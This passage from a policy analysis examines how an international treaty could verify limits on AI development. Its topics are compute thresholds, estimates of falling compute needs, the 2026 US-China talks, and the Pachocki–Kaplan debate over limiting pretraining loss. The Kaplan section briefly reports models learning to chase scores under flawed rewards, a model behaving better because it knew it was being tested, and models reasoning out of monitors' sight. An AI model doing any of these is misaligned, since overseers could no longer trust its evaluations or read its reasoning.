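The reply is that states cannot set a limit until they know roughly what it would prevent. With a known recipe, both sides can work out how much compute a dangerous model requires, what they would give up by staying below that amount, and how much a violation would matter. Under the early scaling law, doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 3%, so a state that secretly trained at twice the limit might gain little. In the invented example, halving the gain from a successful five-month program reduces the detection chance needed from 94% to 31%, which more than offsets the program's greater speed. This argument is weaker if a model's abilities jump while its loss changes slowly, or if the violator exceeds the limit a hundredfold.

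When the route to a technology is known, inspectors also know which step to watch. In 1963, American intelligence analysts called the plutonium route to nuclear weapons "a well-marked trail" and said its early stages looked almost the same as a peaceful program. The known route helped any country that wanted a bomb, but five years later states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on inspectors who follow the production of uranium and plutonium.

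Coe and Vaynman explain why making the material for a weapon is a good step to monitor. The plants are large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases, so checking it would expose far more secrets. If a route has a step that is unavoidable and conspicuous, inspectors can watch that step and leave nearly everything else alone.

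Large training runs are a conspicuous step for now. Inspectors who know the recipe can ask how many chip-hours a company cannot account for, and may not need to see its ideas. Open-ended research depends more on ideas, so inspectors would have to interview scientists and read unpublished code, which would expose the secrets that companies and governments guard most closely. Predictability can therefore ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, even though it shortens breakout time. The benefit probably outweighs the harm while a forbidden run needs tens of thousands of chips, because a violator who knows the recipe still has to use them for weeks. The benefit would shrink quickly if a few hundred chips were enough, because the violator would still know the recipe but inspectors would no longer have a conspicuous step to look for.

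None of this helps if a government does not want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says both sides must be seriously open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced any limit on AI development that inspectors could check. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on these two steps, and neither government's quoted wording mentions verification. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China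 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though some experts thought the working-level contacts could prevent problems from escalating.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Any verifiable limit would need a specific definition.

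The most specific commitment was about weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

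The promise would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that does not, and a state could turn one into the other with a software update after the inspectors had left. To check, each side would have to show the other how its weapons make decisions. The September incident channel requires much less. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, in which states agree on behavior and watch its effects instead of limiting what they may possess. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

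Researchers are ahead of the US and Chinese governments on verification. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) described in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries might check AI commitments through oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure. They caution that some methods are much less mature than others and that any practical arrangement will need more testing and the involvement of officials and companies.

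Counting chips would be the obvious first step in verification, but the United States and China are already fighting over chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes about AI chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen, and BigGo Finance noted that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. A full inventory of China's data centers would show American officials which restricted chips had reached the country and how well Chinese chips were replacing them. Beijing therefore has a good reason to refuse even this simple inspection while the export controls last, whether or not it intends to cheat.

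## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Inspectors can verify a limit by watching chips only while a forbidden training run needs a great many of them, and better methods and data keep lowering the number. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. To go on forbidding that capability, a limit first set at C would have to drop after t years to:

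limit = C / g^t

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 2,000 times the capacity of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips will be enough once g^t reaches 2,000, and the time until then is:

t = ln 2,000 / ln g

This takes about 7 years if g is 3, 3.3 years if g is 10, and 1.9 years if g is 60. At the fastest rate, governments could easily spend longer negotiating the limit than it would last.

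These dates apply only if the hardware and the length of the run stay the same. A violator who runs the chips for a year instead of 90 days needs only a quarter as many, which brings the date forward by about 15 months at g = 3. Faster chips would also bring the date forward if the treaty counted chips, but not if it counted H100-equivalents.

### How researchers have estimated the rate

Researchers usually call this fall a gain in algorithmic efficiency, although better data also contributes to it. The best-known estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level had halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year and a total gain of around 22,000-fold.

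Their statistical model assumes that all developers have equally efficient methods at any given time, though some have much better methods than others. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho called this a potentially devastating rebuttal. With newer data, the 95% interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Whitfill and two colleagues later made their own estimate, also threefold, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

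*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then compared the models' positions with the compute used to train them. The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 a year under the paper's main method and 20 under a simpler regression. Direct comparisons between models gave factors from 2 to 400, with a central value of 10.

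MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. In it, Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had set a new low for the training compute used to reach it. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall for that level. The median slope was 16-fold a year. A weighted average was 60-fold, but Scher chose the weights by judgment. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold. The draft treaty that he and his colleagues had published a month earlier assumed a threefold yearly fall.

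Trend lines like these are often fitted to only a handful of models, so one unrepresentative pair can produce an implausibly steep slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that trend for a year would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They collected the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and October 2025 and calculated the cost of reaching a given test score, which fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition leaves little room for profit on those, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold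 a year. This matches the 2024 figure for training only by coincidence, and it doesn't belong in the erosion formula, because a model can become cheap to run while it remains expensive to train.

In the Epoch AI review, Ho guesses that training compute needs fall about tenfold a year once reinforcement learning and other later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He says his guess could change from day to day. One check compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, an exam-style test. From that difference, Ho estimates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

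| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Years until 16 H100s replace 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 6.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess (2026) | All training | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.9 |

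These figures don't all measure the same thing, and some of the differences in what they measure matter more for a treaty than the figures themselves. A drafter who chose the last row out of caution, or the first out of hope, could overlook those differences.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones use test scores, which also reflect what a model learns afterwards. This later learning can raise scores substantially. Ho and a colleague calculated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. These models also need more compute to run, so a violator with few chips would get slower answers, which would offset some of the saving. Developers also sometimes train their models to do well on the tests, which can make the scores misleading.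 Ho thinks this is a reason to doubt the fast estimates slightly more.

Better data also explains part of the gap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of the published training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The earliest dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. For the latest, a trained filter selects the text from the whole web that most improves a model.

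Using the newest data and methods together, Patel and Han measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 17 years before 16 chips could do the work of 32,000. They say their figure is low because their models were very small, their tests were fairly easy, and they left out data that companies buy from experts or generate with AI, which the leading companies now use heavily.

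Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the gains, though he thinks new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Ho finds the argument persuasive because model designs seem to have changed too little to explain the gains without better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are transformers with broadly similar designs.

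Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, can make the gains look even larger. It takes far less compute than training the small model from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the compute that went into the small model, so they attribute the whole gain to efficiency even when it depends on someone else's large training run.

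A treaty can exploit this dependence, because distillation helps a violator catch up with an existing model but can't produce a capability that no model has yet. If governments stop all training beyond today's frontier, there will be no stronger model for anyone to imitate. MIRI's figures of 16 and 60 measure how fast others catch up, so they apply better to a terrorist group that wants to copy an existing dangerous model than to a state that wants to build the first superintelligence. Guarding the most capable existing models, including the answers they give to outsiders, would also slow groups that want to copy them.

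People inside AI companies may count efficiency in yet another way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were raising efficiency about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes objects that fourfold a year for seven years would come to a 16,000-fold gain, which he finds incredible. He suspects that the figure includes work that keeps larger clusters running smoothly. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they spend more of their time waiting for one another, and then fix the problem. A forecaster who had already counted the extra chips would count the same gain twice by treating the fix as an improvement in efficiency. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

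### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They replaced modern components of a tiny transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

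Most components made little difference, and no single change doubled efficiency. A newer way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) by 1.67, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggests that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine, which would make the modern engine seem more important than it was.

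They couldn't easily test three other improvements on such small models, so they took rough figures from earlier studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is still far short of 22,000:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

The explanation they propose is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the part of the loss that training can remove:

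removable loss = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. In the experiments, α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage thus grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The measured advantage rose from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Removing the main improvements made to the transformer since 2017 barely changed how fast its loss fell as compute grew.

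The other scale-dependent gain came from Chinchilla, in which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas rather than from new experiments.

They then extended the results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to the early transformer is worth 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

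ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 88%

Two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. An earlier version of their paper, which Epoch AI and Forethought both used, extrapolated further and reached a total above 20,000. The latest total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 in the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small inventions or errors in their own curves might explain the gap.

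Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from growth in compute. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, which widened the transformer's lead over the LSTM even in years when nobody improved the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

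No treaty violator would use an LSTM, so inspectors need to know how fast methods improve on current ones. Excluding the 352-fold gain from the transformer itself, methods improved about 9.6-fold between 2017 and 2023, or 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 years before 16 chips could do the work of 32,000. Byrnes similarly estimates that improvements to the core algorithm total perhaps tenfold since 2018, though he relies largely on the same research.

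The 20-year estimate is too optimistic to plan on because it leaves out most data improvements and all of reinforcement learning. Including the 1.5-fold yearly gain from data that Patel and Han measured would cut it to about ten years. Mixture-of-experts may also be worth more than the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP and another that found a factor of 20 for a smaller run. In both studies, the advantage grew with scale. Large gains can also come suddenly, as they did with the transformer. A treaty signed in 2016 that assumed steady small gains would have failed within a couple of years.

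### How far experiments on tiny models can take the argument

Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than about 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated across five powers of ten to 10^22. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

The team also had little earlier research to guide it on how LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers, and an LSTM tuned with the same care might have done better. Ho, who spoke to the lead author, says the experiments were small because the team lacked compute, and wishes somebody would give it more.

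It seems fairly safe to conclude that some important gains grow with scale, and this finding is better supported than the specific figure. The same two changes made up most of the gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, and an earlier study of speech recognition also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. How much the gains will grow at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP is a guess, and the experiments can't establish whether the next big invention will behave in the same way.

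### Do small actors really gain less?

If the pattern continues, developers with small budgets will benefit less from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years. If a new method's efficiency gain grew with scale as the transformer's did, the gain would be about 36 times as large in a run of 10^26 FLOP as in one of 10^22 FLOP.

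Forethought concludes that limits on the size of training runs would last longer than MIRI assumed, which weakens the case for banning research. It is less hopeful about a plan like *AI 2040*, which lets training runs grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress, because a method whose advantage depends on scale becomes too useful to miss as runs get larger. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100.

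A cluster small enough to go unmonitored under a treaty could still run much larger experiments than these. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^16 FLOP in less than two seconds and 10^18 FLOP, the top of the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, in under three minutes. They could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the estimated gain is 3,360, in about 23 days. The owner of such a cluster could therefore get the gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the notable models of 2023, though not those of the leading developers. GPT-4 took about 1,500 times as much compute as that 23-day run, and if the curves hold that far, the transformer's advantage at that scale is about 17 times larger. Even so, the figure of less than 100-fold comes from experiments on the scale of a student's project, so it is little reassurance about a secret one. A future method that improved efficiency only above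 10^24 FLOP would help inspectors more, but nobody knows whether the next method will work that way.

A violator's secret project with a few chips and an excellent dataset might even gain more from a year's progress in data than a company with a giant cluster. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas a very large one can absorb almost any text. Forethought cites research suggesting that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all.

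The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives some idea of what small developers have gained. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train the model in 2019. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a program called nanochat. Training took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. Byrnes guesses that the roughly 600-fold saving breaks down into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for using the chips more fully, 5 for better algorithms and 8 for better data. Only the last two factors reduce the number of operations needed, and by this estimate they come to about 1.7-fold a year together. The total saving is a matter of record, and it is well below what tenfold a year would have produced.

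The compute needed to reach a capability that no model yet has seems more likely to fall two- or threefold a year than 60-fold, with a real chance of a sudden drop. The compute needed to copy an existing model could quite possibly fall tenfold or more a year. A treaty that uses one rate for both is likely to get at least one of them wrong.

### Will AI agents speed up the fall?

All these estimates describe research done mostly by people. If AI makes that research k times as fast, the factor g by which the required compute falls each year becomes g^k, and the wait until each date in the opening example is divided by k. Doubling the speed turns a threefold yearly fall into a ninefold one and shortens the seven years to three and a half.

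OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026), although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

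A model that can finish a task can't necessarily find a better training method. Owen and Bye (2026) tested that second ability more directly for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked leading models to invent a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

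That is a single technique, and Owen and Bye call the results early. AI does much better when it gets a score right away showing whether a change has helped. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect found that agents could beat human experts at optimizing models of about GPT-2's size. Choosing better training data is a similar problem, since a researcher can try a filter, train a small model and look at the result. Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Patel and Han, who agreed that progress in data might speed up a lot once AI does the research. If so, agents would first speed up the kind of gain that helps small models most, and inspectors could rely less on small training runs staying harmless.

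Progress since the spring is another reason not to rely on the 15%. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Epoch AI sees signs of AI's help in the public record of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

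The fastest scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Economists who study this loop describe its strength with a number, r. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and if r is above 1, the loop speeds up by itself. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho says many of them assume that efficiency triples each year, and that assuming a tenfold yearly gain would raise them several times over. But these estimates also attribute to research some gains that came from bigger training runs, and correcting this would lower them. Ho considers a runaway loop less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence.

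A cap on training runs would probably weaken the loop, because AI researchers could not properly test methods that depend on scale or fully benefit from them. It would do less to stop them from improving data or designing new reinforcement learning tasks. A data shortage might slow the loop, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage would not stop it. Another limit is the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results, which Phil Trammell examined for Epoch AI in July 2026.

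Ho, though a skeptic, gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold within a year. At that rate, the 32,000-chip run would fit on 16 chips after about eight months, and a treaty body that revised its limits every six months would have to lower them about 300-fold each time.

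## Whether one measurable quantity still tracks capability

A treaty needs a quantity to limit, and nearly every law and proposal so far uses training compute. Negotiators can keep lowering the limit as methods improve, but that works only while models trained with more compute are generally more capable. By late 2026, that link was doubtful enough that senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly debating what to measure instead.

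### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers chose training compute largely because developers can estimate it before a run and inspectors can check it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and state laws in California and New York use 10^26.

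The article recommends using a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, because compute predicts abilities less well than it predicts loss. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until their scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute was a useful measure for regulators while pretraining drove progress, because it let them see who was scaling up and predict roughly what kind of advance would follow. Reasoning models undermine the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP because much of these models' ability comes from what happens after pretraining.

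### How the link weakened

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a new pretraining run. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and released it less than a month after V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 on its capability index and R1 at 140. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

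A treaty could also count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but states would have to agree on how to count it. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU counts the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Two states using different definitions could both report honestly and still accuse each other of cheating. The United States and Russia similarly could not agree on which warheads to count.

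Letting a model reason for longer raises its ability without changing the total computation used in training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it reasons for 100,000 tokens first. An inspector reading the training records would see the same figure in both cases. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, scored about three points higher than the standard GPT-5.5, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This extra ability requires more chip time with every use, so a state with few chips could use it only sparingly.

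A distilled model's training run may fall far below a compute threshold, even though its ability depends on the much larger run that produced the model it imitates. The EU's method would count the compute used to generate the larger model's answers, but that may be tiny compared with the compute used to train the larger model.

A single final training run also takes only a small part of a leading company's compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three things the company would report about its pace: how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. But according to 机器之心, he thinks a company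 might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing restricted its research.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 already fall below the training-compute thresholds in California and New York. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. If efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, this change would offset only one or two years of progress.

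backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on compute, and notes that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that "most" models may not include Fable, Anthropic's most capable line. He guessed that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10^26. That is 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which inspectors could still hope to find. The smaller Claude models would be harder to catch, so it matters which of them a treaty is supposed to prevent.

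### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. He reasons that surprising new abilities come mainly from predicting text better, so loss should track general intelligence no matter how much of the research is done by AI. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

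He also published OpenAI's loss figures, which companies normally keep secret. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing notable mathematics. An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the mathematical model. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

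*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, by 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Reaching that range from 0.732 would have taken OpenAI about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the older rate, but would take 2.5 to 4 months at the recent one. Negotiators who chose that range as their limit in 2025 would have thought they had plenty of time.

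Loss has advantages as a limit. It summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and models don't reach a maximum score as they do on ordinary tests. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so an agreement could halt a model's development before that stage. Kaplan agrees that loss now reflects ability much better than total training compute does.

Yet capability and loss have moved quite separately for years at a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built through the end of 2025. In 2026 loss fell much faster, but the index's rise did not speed up as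 much.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The simplest is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The table shows OpenAI's losses next to scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, as 机器之心 reports them. The last two columns apply hypothetical limits.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Would a loss limit of 0.89 stop it? | Would a score limit of 140 stop it? |
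|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which is more capable. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 133 and 140.5, respectively. Loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, as Kaplan says in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

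A treaty might still reasonably restrict a base model with low loss, such as GPT-4.5, before anyone applies reinforcement learning to it, because the low loss makes it a better starting point for that training. But it would be a mistake to assume that every model above the loss limit is safe.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily raise a model's loss without making it less capable after reinforcement learning. They normally lower the loss near the end of pretraining by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, but they could change that schedule or train the model partly on a different objective. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it treats any text containing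 a Z as impossible, but it could be as capable as you like.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is less worried because he thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though he accepts that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular set of text. A company that wants to stay honest might resist the temptation, but a government hiding a forbidden program would have a strong reason to manipulate the measure.

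Kaplan still objects that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other ways its developers didn't intend.

As evidence, Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining did better. He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

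OpenAI worries about the opposite problem, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan concedes that there are signs of this at both companies but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Four audit scores are too few to show which danger is greater. Even so, developers under a loss limit seem likely to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, because they could still make progress there.

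### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov tried to measure how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one he measured the loss of the base model and looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. He then fitted a simple equation:

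score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The number c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss, and it came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, which includes the effect of better pretraining. Dividing the two gives:

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

Open-weight models with a fixed loss improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. In a little over two years, models would still gain the 15.5 points that separate GPT-4o from o1. Ivanov thinks a slowdown of that size may be worth having.

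The equation fits the data closely, explaining about 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov got much the same result whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. This addresses one criticism of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and recent models have trained on more code than older ones, which might exaggerate their progress.

The main weakness is that nobody was limiting loss when developers made these models. If a treaty blocked better pretraining, companies would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning and inference, and the gain at a fixed loss might well exceed 6.9 points a year. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that open-weight developers train their models more aggressively to do well on tests than the leading companies do. If they do this more than they used to, part of the 6.9 points is not real ability. Ivanov is unsure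 whether the result applies to the leading companies, and he does not address whether developers would inflate their loss.

### Checking a loss figure

An inspector can count chips without seeing a model, but to check a loss figure they need the model itself or a trusted way to run it. Measuring the loss of a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes only about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under an hour. It is harder to make sure that the figure measures what the developer says it does.

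Each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI's figure for its best internal model is 0.732 and Anthropic's is 0.225, but the lower figure doesn't mean Anthropic's model predicts text better. Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves.

Loss per token depends partly on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and a minimum allowed loss of 0.70 per token would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a rule that ignored this difference would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number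 of characters instead, and OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy.

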